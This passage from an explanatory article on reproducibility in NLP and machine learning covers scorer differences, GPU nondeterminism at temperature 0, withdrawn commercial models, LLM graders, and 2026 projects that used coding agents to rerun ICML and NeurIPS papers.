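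The version of the system's own code had by far the largest effect on scores. A link to a repository is therefore not enough to reproduce a score if the code keeps changing after publication. This comparison is less controlled than the others, because the version tested would not run in the container and its scores changed between runs.

Upgrading PyTorch lowered the score significantly on TrecQA but not on WikiQA, while four older releases gave identical scores. The maths library, the processor and the number of threads had no statistically significant effect, but they can still change which system appears to be the best. Switching the maths library changed the TrecQA score by 0.019, a larger difference than eight of the last ten changes in Crane's list of record results for that dataset.

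Crane used one small network and software that is long out of date, so the exact numbers are of little use for judging current systems. A change of environment can affect scores far more than it did in most of Crane's tests, as the gap between the essay grader's scores on a Mac and in a container shows. Crane also points out that users cannot control how many threads a graphics processor runs, and that some operations in Nvidia's neural network library can give different results each time.

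### The scoring script

Two teams can get different scores from the same system output if they use different scorers. Programs for named-entity recognition usually label each word as the beginning of a name, the inside of a name, or outside any name. In "Angela Merkel visited Paris", "Angela" should get a beginning label and "Merkel" an inside label. Suppose the program labels "Paris" correctly but gives both "Angela" and "Merkel" inside labels, which is improper because the name has no beginning. A lenient scorer treats "Angela" as the beginning and counts both names as correct, for an F1 of 1. A strict scorer discards "Angela Merkel" and counts only "Paris", for an F1 of 0.67.

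In *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, Lignos and Kamyab (2020) tried to replicate a model from a popular toolkit and found that two scorers treated improper label sequences differently. One scorer gave F1 scores about 0.5 points higher on a standard English dataset. That difference is about twice Ma and Hovy's published lead over Lample and co-workers on the same dataset.

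In 2018, Matt Post described similar problems with BLEU in translation. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* lists the four causes he found. Researchers choose different BLEU settings, such as how to use several human translations of the same sentence. They also split the human translations into words differently, which Post considered the most serious problem. Papers often omit these details, and some test sets exist in several versions.

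Newer metrics compare meanings instead of exact words, using BERT, a language model that turns text into embeddings. Researchers judge such a metric by how closely its scores correlate with human ratings of the same translations. *Reproducibility Issues* tested four of these metrics and found reproducibility problems with three, some of them severe. Yanran Chen, Jonas Belouadi and Steffen Eger, who wrote the paper, had expected the newer metrics to be more reproducible than BLEU because the designers knew about the earlier problems.

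Researchers who reran the metric MoverScore reproduced five of seven correlations exactly. The other two, for translations from Finnish and Latvian, were about 0.01 and 0.03 lower than reported. MoverScore's designers told the researchers that they had changed the preprocessing for these two languages, a change that appeared in neither the paper nor the code. The designers of another metric, SentSim, had compared its scores with the wrong column of a data file instead of the human ratings, which inflated the results by five points.

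The most important problem involved a metric called BaryScore. Its designers reported that it clearly outperformed MoverScore, but the correlations they gave for MoverScore were much lower than those Chen and co-workers found.

| Test set | Source of the scores | BaryScore | MoverScore | BaryScore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Published | 0.773 | 0.704 | 0.069 |
| 2015 | Rerun | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.004 |
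| 2016 | Published | 0.721 | 0.657 | 0.064 |
| 2016 | Rerun | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.000 |

When Chen and co-workers reran BaryScore, its correlations were close to the published ones, so rerunning BaryScore alone would have looked like a successful reproduction. Its reported lead disappeared only when they also reran the system it was reported to outperform.

### An AI-text detector with several problems at once

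A recent rerun shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) reproduced a system that Piotr Przybyła and co-workers entered in a 2023 shared task. The system uses versions of the language model GPT-2 to measure how predictable each word of a text is, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The basic version combines these measurements with a second language model that reads the whole text, and the extended version also considers word frequency and grammar. One task was to tell human texts from AI texts, and the other was to identify which of six models wrote a text.

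Skurla and colleagues rebuilt the system from the paper, using the released code to check details. They also ran that code with a few repairs. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Task and language | Version | Published | Authors' code | Rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI, English | Basic | 0.740 | 0.603 | 0.810 |
| Human or AI, English | Extended | 0.810 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Human or AI, Spanish | Basic | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.717 |
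| Human or AI, Spanish | Extended | 0.710 | 0.655 | 0.743 |
| Which model, English | Basic | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
| Which model, English | Extended | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Which model, Spanish | Basic | 0.620 | 0.534 | 0.592 |
| Which model, Spanish | Extended | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.567 |

The rebuilt system's scores differed from the published ones by 0.008 to 0.070, with five better and three worse. The authors' own code did worse, with all eight scores lower than the published ones by 0.018 to 0.137.

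Skurla and colleagues found several discrepancies between the paper and the code. According to the paper, its authors set aside a random 20% of the training data to decide when to stop training, but the code divides the data by topic. The paper also describes a rule for choosing the stopping point, while the code trains for 20 passes through the data and saves the predictions after each pass. The released code may not be the version that produced the published scores.

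Two Spanish language models that the system depends on were no longer available in their original form by November 2025, so Skurla and colleagues had to substitute others. They also noticed small differences between the outputs of versions 4 and 5 of Transformers, a widely used library for running language models.

The different data split is a plausible cause of the largest drop in scores for the original authors' code, but Skurla and colleagues did not test its effect separately. The missing Spanish models cannot explain that drop, because it was on English texts. The stopping rule is not an obvious cause either, because Skurla and colleagues added it before running the code.

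Skurla and colleagues trained the rebuilt system with three seeds, which shows where chance could explain a different score. For the extended English detector, the scores averaged 0.793 with a standard deviation of 0.077, so the published 0.810 is well within one standard deviation of the average. When the basic version had to identify which model had written a Spanish text, the scores averaged 0.589 with a standard deviation of only 0.003, so the published 0.620 is about ten standard deviations higher. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but something other than chance almost certainly caused a gap this large. The substituted Spanish models are an obvious possible cause.

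### What each remedy can fix

Researchers have proposed many ways to make reruns more reliable, and each deals with only some of the causes.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Different random numbers in repeated runs | Other software or hardware |
| Pinned versions, a list of the exact library versions | Changes caused by library updates | Drivers, processors, files that go offline |
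| Container | Missing or incompatible software | Drivers and hardware outside the container |
| Shared scoring program | Different formulas and ways of splitting text | Wrong settings or input files |
| Checklist | Forgotten details | Wrong or incomplete answers |
| Several runs | Relying on one lucky or unlucky run | Errors that affect every run |

Fixing the random seed works well for reproducing scores if nothing else changes. Crane repeatedly trained the same network with the same seed in the same environment and got the same scores. But Reimers and Gurevych point out that there is no good reason to prefer one seed to another. A score from a fixed seed is easier to repeat, but it may still be unusually high for that system.

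Pinning versions would have prevented the drop that Crane saw after upgrading PyTorch, and a single command can list the installed versions. Many researchers still don't provide such a list. *Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined 1,008 code repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers. About 95% had a readme file, but only 39.2% had one of the two usual files for listing required software. The share of projects that list their requirements is somewhat higher, because some list them elsewhere. The share with these files was no higher at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, even though it explicitly asks authors for them.

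Containers go further by packaging the libraries themselves. Garneau and colleagues put their rerun in a container, but one library still had to match the host computer's graphics drivers, so the container might not work on another machine.

*From Guidelines to Practice* describes one of the few experiments that tested ways to help people run research code. In it, 47 participants each tried to run one program, and most of the programs were for NLP or machine learning. Some participants got the original documentation, some got documentation that the researchers had improved using a checklist, and some got the improved documentation and a ready-made computing environment.

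| Condition | Participants | Success rate | Errors per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 18 | 72% | 3.6 |
| Improved documentation | 19 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Improved documentation and ready-made environment | 10 | 90% | 0.8 |

The differences in success rate were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few participants, but participants with the ready-made environment had significantly fewer problems caused by the repository, such as missing files and broken dependencies, than either other group. Better documentation alone did not significantly reduce these problems. The original and improved repositories contained different implementations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the documentation. Success meant getting the program to run and produce output, whether or not the output matched any published score.

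The evidence for checklists is weaker still. When a checklist in a NeurIPS reproducibility programme asked for code or other materials, more than 75% of submissions included them, and reviewers considered papers with better checklist answers more reproducible. But *From Guidelines to Practice* notes that most studies of checklists measure how completely authors report their work, not whether anyone can reproduce it. A checklist would have caught the wrong column in the SentSim file only if someone had checked the data.

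The best remedy for differences in scoring is for everyone to use the same program and report its settings. Post released such a program for BLEU, called SacreBLEU, which prints each score with a short code that identifies the settings. BERTScore, the oldest of the BERT-based metrics that Chen and co-workers tested, has a similar code. When they reran it, its correlations were within about 0.003 of the published ones. They mention the lack of such a code as one reason BaryScore and MoverScore were harder to reproduce.

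Reporting several runs doesn't make the scores identical, but it shows how large a difference to expect. Ma and Hovy's program had a standard deviation of 0.24 points between seeds. If two teams each ran it once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of

0.24 × √2 = 0.34 points

If each team reported the average of ten runs instead, it would be

0.24 × √(2/10) = 0.11 points

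A half-point gap between two single runs would then be unsurprising, but the same gap between two averages would be strong evidence that the teams had done something differently.

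## Why results from large language models change between runs

Researchers who test a large language model usually use an existing model instead of training their own, so training seeds no longer affect a rerun. But the model generates new text for every test, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Many models also run only on a company's servers, where the company can change or withdraw them.

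### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which users can often set. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring tokens more likely. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

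At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This method, called greedy decoding, uses no random numbers, so the same model and prompt should always give the same text. Many researchers rely on this and run a test only once at temperature 0.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

A token's score comes from very long sums and, as in training, rounding makes their results depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so any result between the two is rounded to one of them. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

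(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1, because 1.0016 and then 1.0027 both round to 1

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers. Order can still change the last digits of other FP32 sums, but the errors are far smaller.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. The common explanation for changing results, that a GPU does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore incomplete.

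The batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, does change between runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a different batch size makes the software split its sums into different blocks, which changes the order of the additions. Someone who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers because other people were sending more requests the second time.

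Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the two runs chose different words and continued from different texts.

### How much scores change at temperature 0

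Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
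|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, which the abstract describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst settings must be larger. For 12 values with a standard deviation of 9.15, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the best setting must have solved at least six more problems than the worst. The standard deviation of 9.15 points is within the range of 5 to 15 points that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found when only the random seed changed.

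The small number of problems in AIME'24 explains part of the effect. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point, even though its responses to more than 90% of the problems diverged. Most of those differences must have either not changed whether the final answer was correct or cancelled out in the total. With FP32, only 2.2% of the responses diverged.

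Response length varied much more than accuracy on the longer tasks. For the first model in the table, the standard deviation of response length across the settings averaged about 9,200 tokens per AIME'24 problem. This is a serious problem for research on shortening models' reasoning, because researchers could mistake the effect of a hardware change for the effect of their method.

All four models are small by current standards, and Yuan and colleagues did not test any with more than 70 billion parameters. The effect may be larger or smaller in newer models, but it can occur in any model that rounds its sums and runs in batches of varying size.

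### What it takes to make generation repeatable

The simplest remedy is to do all calculations in FP32, which takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged with it.

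Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations to be batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS has built this into SGLang, its software for running language models. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), batch-invariant calculation makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. The method removes the variation on one kind of GPU, but GPUs with different architectures can still give different results.

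*Accelerating the Mitigation* presents ReproFuse, a method that also gives identical results across GPU architectures. It restricts the arithmetic to one operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. An international standard fixes how the result is rounded. Researchers can use such methods only if they run the model themselves, because someone who pays for access to a commercial model cannot control the batches or the hardware.

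Making generation repeatable, like fixing a training seed, does not make a single run more representative. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers with enough computing power generate several answers at a temperature above 0 and report the average with error bars. They suggest FP32 for those who can do only one greedy run.

In their own results, averaging over more runs reduced the variation. They compared average accuracies on AIME'24 across six hardware settings, using BF16 and a temperature of 0.7. For the model that varied most at temperature 0, the standard deviation across settings was 1.7 points when each average covered 16 runs and 0.4 points when it covered 64. With FP32, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.7 points, so FP32 was less stable than BF16 at 64 runs. Differences this small probably come more from random sampling than from rounding.

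### When the provider changes or withdraws a model

Repeated runs can average out rounding and random draws, but they cannot correct for a change to the model itself. A general name such as GPT-4o can refer to different versions over time. OpenAI also offers dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and promises not to change them in ways that affect their output. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, wanted to know whether OpenAI keeps this promise, but too few of the studies they examined had recorded a dated version.

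Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun experiments that used it. A second team can try a newer model, but that is reproduction under varied conditions, and a different score is weak evidence about whether the original one was correct.

### Rerunning software engineering studies that used commercial models

Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce studies from ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024, two major software engineering conferences. The studies used language models for tasks such as translating or summarising program code. From ASE, the team included only papers with an ACM badge for their artifacts, expecting these to be easier to rerun.

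| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experiments with large language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to have complete code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Most of the 85 papers dropped out for reasons unrelated to language models. Of these papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had artifacts too incomplete to use. Among the 18 that looked promising, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified library versions, and withdrawn models affected at least four of them. About half of the papers with ACM's badge for reusable artifacts did not meet the badge's requirements when Angermeir and colleagues tried them a year later.

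Authors also left out basic information about the models. Eight of the 85 papers did not name the model, using only terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and only 29 stated the temperature.

Angermeir and colleagues planned to run each of the five remaining studies 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. Four studies reached 30 runs, at a total of about $30 to $40 per study. The fifth, by Pan and co-workers, cost about $30 per run, so they stopped after 15. They treated a published score as likely reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the rerun scores, a range they estimated with a statistical method called the Bayesian bootstrap.

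| Study and score | Published | Middle 95% of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Pan, correct translations of Python code (%) | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 |
| Pan, correct translations of Go code (%) | 85.5 | 50.1 to 54.5 |
| Ahmed, summaries of Java code | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Ahmed, summaries of PHP code | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 |
| Zhou, precision in finding security flaws (%) | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 |
| Xiao, reading system logs from a Mac | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 |

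Random variation cannot explain the gap for Pan and co-workers' translations, since even the best of the 15 runs got only 56% for Python. Pan and co-workers had not stated which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose one from June 2023. Angermeir's team also had to assemble the software for running the translated programs. A difference in either the model version or this software could have caused the gap.

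Ahmed and colleagues ran most of their experiments on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has withdrawn, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only a comparison that used GPT-3.5. They again had to guess which version. The original study found that its way of writing prompts improved summaries of code. In the reruns, it still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP.

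The two studies that were partly reproduced are hard to compare, because the 95% test is easier to pass when scores vary widely. Zhou and co-workers' precision passed, although it ranged from 50% to 82% between runs of the same configuration. Xiao and co-workers' system failed on the Mac logs, although its score was only 0.015 below the lower limit. Xiao's system is still the more convincing success, because 25 of the 32 scores that the team checked for it passed and most of the others were close.

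### Different data analyses from one prompt

Small differences between runs can grow more when a model makes a series of decisions. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write a program that combined 12 annual files, identified people who had been reappointed, calculated reappointment rates, tested whether the rates were related to the number of appointments, and drew a graph.

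Each model received the task both as one prompt and as five prompts in sequence. Cui and Alexander used four temperatures from 0 to 1 and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini did not allow a choice of temperature and always ran at 1.

Runs with identical settings often gave different results, sometimes even at temperature 0. The estimated relationship between appointments and reappointment rates varied in size and sign. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, but a few single-prompt runs could have led to the opposite conclusion.

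The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander think come from different ways of preparing the data. The programs differed in how they sorted records, which affected who counted as a first appointment, and in how they treated missing organisation names. Some left out entire files. The instructions did not specify these choices. The clusters are more informative than an average of all the runs, which would mix several different analyses.

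Some mistakes recurred in every run. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with a single prompt, but with five prompts it failed every time at the second step because it mishandled a file path. Ten identical results would therefore not have shown that the program was correct.

Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the whole distribution of results. They tested only one task and did not let the models inspect their results and correct errors, which current AI agents can do.

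### Language models as graders

Researchers also use language models instead of scoring scripts to grade texts, including other models' answers and scientific papers. The score can then change between runs even if the text stays the same.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study of this problem that Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland published in October 2026. The team had each language model review 200 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews in total. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, did so for just over 30%. The 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not change, although the headline of Voss's article calls it "drift".

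The differences were mostly small. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

Requiring ten identical scores is also a strict test. If nine reviews give a paper a 6 and one gives it a 7, the paper fails, although 36 of the 45 possible pairs of reviews agree. If every paper that failed did so by a single review, the share of all pairs that agree would be

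56.5% + 43.5% × 36/45 = 91.3%

Two reviews of the same paper by GPT-6-Sol could therefore agree up to 91% of the time.

A model that rates papers consistently across runs can still rate them inaccurately. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), one model gave 150 papers an average rating of 3.95 and another gave the same papers an average of 8.43, so at least one of them must have been far off.

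The way a grader combines its judgements also affects how much the result varies between runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, had two models each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 45 submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 30. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual points of the grading scheme. When its judgements changed, they more often concerned a point that decided whether a submission passed.

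Even rare changes in the verdicts on individual points can add up. If a submission has to pass ten points, and each has an independent 95% chance of getting the same verdict in a second grading, all ten verdicts will match the first grading only about 60% of the time. *Into the Unknown* used GPT-6-Astra as its grader and took the majority verdict of the grader's four runs.

### Scoring saved outputs again

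Recalculating a score from saved outputs avoids most of these problems. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) tested six systems that answer business questions by writing database queries, and released all their outputs. One command recalculates all the scores, tables and figures without running a language model, and the results are identical byte for byte. Lee scored the outputs with fixed rules because using a language model as the grader would have made this impossible.

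Lee distinguishes replay, which reuses saved outputs, from generating the outputs again. Generating them again requires the same model parameters, the same software and similar hardware, and may still give different answers even at temperature 0. Reruns of Nisioi and co-workers' text simplification program similarly gave identical SARI scores for the original output but not for new output.

Replay requires every input to the score to be fixed. Lee's evaluation included the cost of running each query, based on how long it took, and at first this figure changed slightly with every recalculation. Lee solved this by measuring the time once and saving it with the outputs.

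Saved outputs make scoring mistakes easier to find. Lee corrected six faults in the evaluation, two of which had changed the reported numbers. In one of them, the program had divided the number of wrong answers by the number of all tasks instead of the number that a system had answered. Anyone with the saved outputs can check such a calculation, even after a provider has withdrawn the model. But finding out whether the saved run was typical or unusually good requires new outputs from the same model.

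## What reruns by coding agents have found

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and react to the results. In 2026 several projects used coding agents to check hundreds or thousands of papers, compared with the 29 original papers in the 2021 pool. These projects cover machine learning in general or other sciences, and their overall totals do not separate NLP papers from the rest. They also count claims, such as "method A is more accurate than method B", or problems in the code, rather than identical scores. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with the 15% of scores that matched exactly in the 2021 pool.

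### How an agent reruns a paper

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the largest of the machine-learning projects as a public challenge with alphaXiv, a website for research papers. An agent following Hugging Face's instructions, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, extracts a paper's main claims, collects the artifacts, sets up the software, runs experiments and compares the results with the published ones. Each of these steps requires judgement, and the agent records them all in a public logbook, with one page per claim.

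The percentage of a paper's claims that reproduce depends partly on how an agent divides the paper into claims, since a table of ten scores could count as one claim or ten. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent made twelve runs across four papers and matched all 158 targets it had recorded. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and differed in how close their numbers came to the originals.

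If a paper has no released code or data, the agent has to rebuild the experiment from the paper. If code was released, the agent has to decide whether it is usable. *Release-code audit*, a page from one participant's logbook, describes a repository with three notebooks (files that mix code with its saved output). The repository had no list of library versions, no commands for running the experiments and no guide to which code produced which figure. The participant's agent read the notebooks but chose not to run them, though a more persistent agent might have tried.

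Agents, like people, have trouble setting up the software. *PaperRepro* (2026) presents a multi-agent system that checks social science papers, and lists complex software environments and unclear instructions among the reasons the system can fail to run the code. The system can also miss small errors in the code and small mismatches between the code and the paper.

The agent then has to choose how much of the original experiment to run. Hugging Face asked for at least one substantial experiment per claim where feasible, and told agents to label any much smaller run "toy". Agents could also replace the paper's language model with a similar one if the model was not the paper's own contribution. Hugging Face still counted such a rerun as a full reproduction if the logbook documented the swap. Belz and colleagues would call this a reproduction under varied conditions.

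Some toy experiments hardly tested the paper. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena worked on a paper about running language models on very long texts. The experiment gave ten short mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, which solved three. It used neither long texts nor the paper's method, so it is not evidence for or against the published results. JIghomena expected the experiment to earn only the points for toy experiments.

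The last step is to decide whether the scores match. In a sample entry in Hugging Face's instructions, an F1 of 0.841 counts as reproducing a published 0.843 because the difference is "within noise". Whether a difference of 0.2 percentage points is within noise depends on the system. It is less than the standard deviation between seeds for Ma and Hovy's program, but about four times the standard deviation for Bohnet and colleagues' tagger on the dataset where its scores varied least.

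### The ICML 2026 challenge

The challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. A language model judged whether each logbook's evidence supported the claims. The categories in the table overlap.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
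| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

Abid reports 35,908 claims. That would be 16 per paper if they were all different, but it is only about five per logbook, the same average as for the two most successful participants. The total therefore probably counts a claim once for each logbook that covers it.

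Verified claims were concentrated in some of the papers. About half of the papers (51%) had at least one verified claim, and 12% reproduced fully. If every paper had five claims, each with the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 13% to match the 51%, and almost no paper would reproduce fully. The concentration is what one would expect if a missing dataset or a broken program usually affects most of a paper's claims at once, as it did for several of the papers that Wieling and colleagues reran.

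The challenge did not show the other 49% of papers to be wrong. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to limited-scale experiments and missing artifacts.

The scoring rules gave participants a reason to reach a definite verdict, because a verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result earned one and an inconclusive result earned none. ProCreations, who came second, wrote a post about the result, and a commenter replied with a recount of the public data.

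| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Verified claims | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Falsified claims | 160 | 267 |
| Toy results | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive results | 8 | 18 |

These two participants wrote about a tenth of all the logbooks, so their working habits affect the totals. Fewer than 1% of their results were inconclusive. Both definite verdicts earned two points, so they had no reason to prefer either. Still, one participant falsified 8% of claims and the other 14%. They did not work on exactly the same papers, which may explain part of the difference.

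The recount in reply to ProCreations also found 405 claims that one logbook had verified and another had falsified. These claims come from 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242. Differences between judges cannot explain the conflicts, because one model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook.

In one case the two logbooks recorded tests of different values. The claim was a mathematical corollary covering a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 in 60 variants and found that the corollary failed there. Another participant tested four lower values in three variants each, found a mismatch at 0.66 and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own verdict, and the commenter concluded that a verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper. If ProCreations's calculation is right, the corollary is false as stated,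 even if it holds for lower values.

The challenge's totals also combine checks of corollaries with reruns of NLP systems, which are very different tasks. The problems that Abid lists as confirmed are similarly mixed. One was a flawed theorem about robustness. Another was a program that trained with a different loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) from the one in the paper's theory. In a third case, the evaluation was distorted by padding tokens, which are filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long and which a scoring script should normally ignore.

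Some authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers. Human reviewers found other falsifications to be wrong, and Abid argues that agents still need human oversight to spot flawed assumptions.

### SAI's audit of the ICML oral papers

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to audit all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reruns. If both numbers are right, at least one rerun did not use public code. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight of those.

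News accounts differ on whether these 34 and eight papers are out of 105 or 92. 机器之心 uses 105, the number of completed reruns. Another Chinese article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), uses 92, the number of papers with at least five claims that SAI could check.

| Share of claims reproduced | Papers | Out of 92 | Out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40% | 34 | 37% | 32% |
| More than 80% | 8 | 9% | 8% |

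The two bases probably come from the same data, since 机器之心 reports that SAI calculated separate results for papers with at least one, three or five checkable claims. The base of 92 is more likely to be right because 程 states which papers it includes. In that case, any of the other 13 papers could also have passed the 40% mark, so the share for all 105 would be between 32% and 45%.

SAI reproduced at most 40% of the claims in each of the remaining 58 of the 92 papers. 程 also describes these papers as impossible to reproduce, but many of them may have reproduced in part.

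SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on the minimum number of checkable claims required to include a paper. These figures count a claim as a failure if SAI never ran the experiment, stopped it early or lacked the hardware for it. Excluding these claims raises the median to between 42% and 50%.

The usual causes of failure were broken code, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies and results that differed from the paper. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

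机器之心 also describes two problems that someone could confirm without a full rerun. One paper said its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of ratings by a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge model nor a script to calculate the ratings.

SAI estimated from Google Cloud's public prices that rerunning every experiment in an ICML oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900. The estimate was over $100,000 each for 17 papers, and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive one. Hugging Face gave $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who joined its challenge and asked for it. Many participants must have had to choose between a paper that was cheap to rerun and a small-scale test of a more expensive one.

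The two projects tested papers from the same conference but had very different success rates. The two leading participants in the challenge verified 91% and 83% of their claims, while SAI's median was about 30%. Participants could choose their papers and replace models, and they lost points for inconclusive results. SAI took on every oral paper and counted experiments it did not run as failures. These rules probably account for much of the gap, so neither project gives a good estimate of how often machine-learning results reproduce.

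### Checking papers against their code

An agent can find many problems without repeating the experiments, which makes it practical to check a random sample of papers. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 empirical papers at random from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, looks in a paper's repository for the code behind each result and compares it with the paper's description. A second pass then tries to refute the findings.

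AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the 100 papers, but it found code behind every traced result for only 8%. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or mismatches between the paper and the code.

The 8% measures how often the linked code is complete, not how often it reproduces the published scores. A paper fails this test if the code for one minor table is missing, even if everything else would rerun, and it can pass even if its code no longer runs or gives different scores. The figure does show that linked code rarely covers the whole paper, which Garneau and colleagues also found with the ablations for the word embedding program.

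Iversen and colleagues also had 11 machine-learning researchers check 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. The researchers judged two of the 120 (1.7%) incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Most of the reported discrepancies are therefore probably real. The check does not measure how many problems AuditOwl overlooked.

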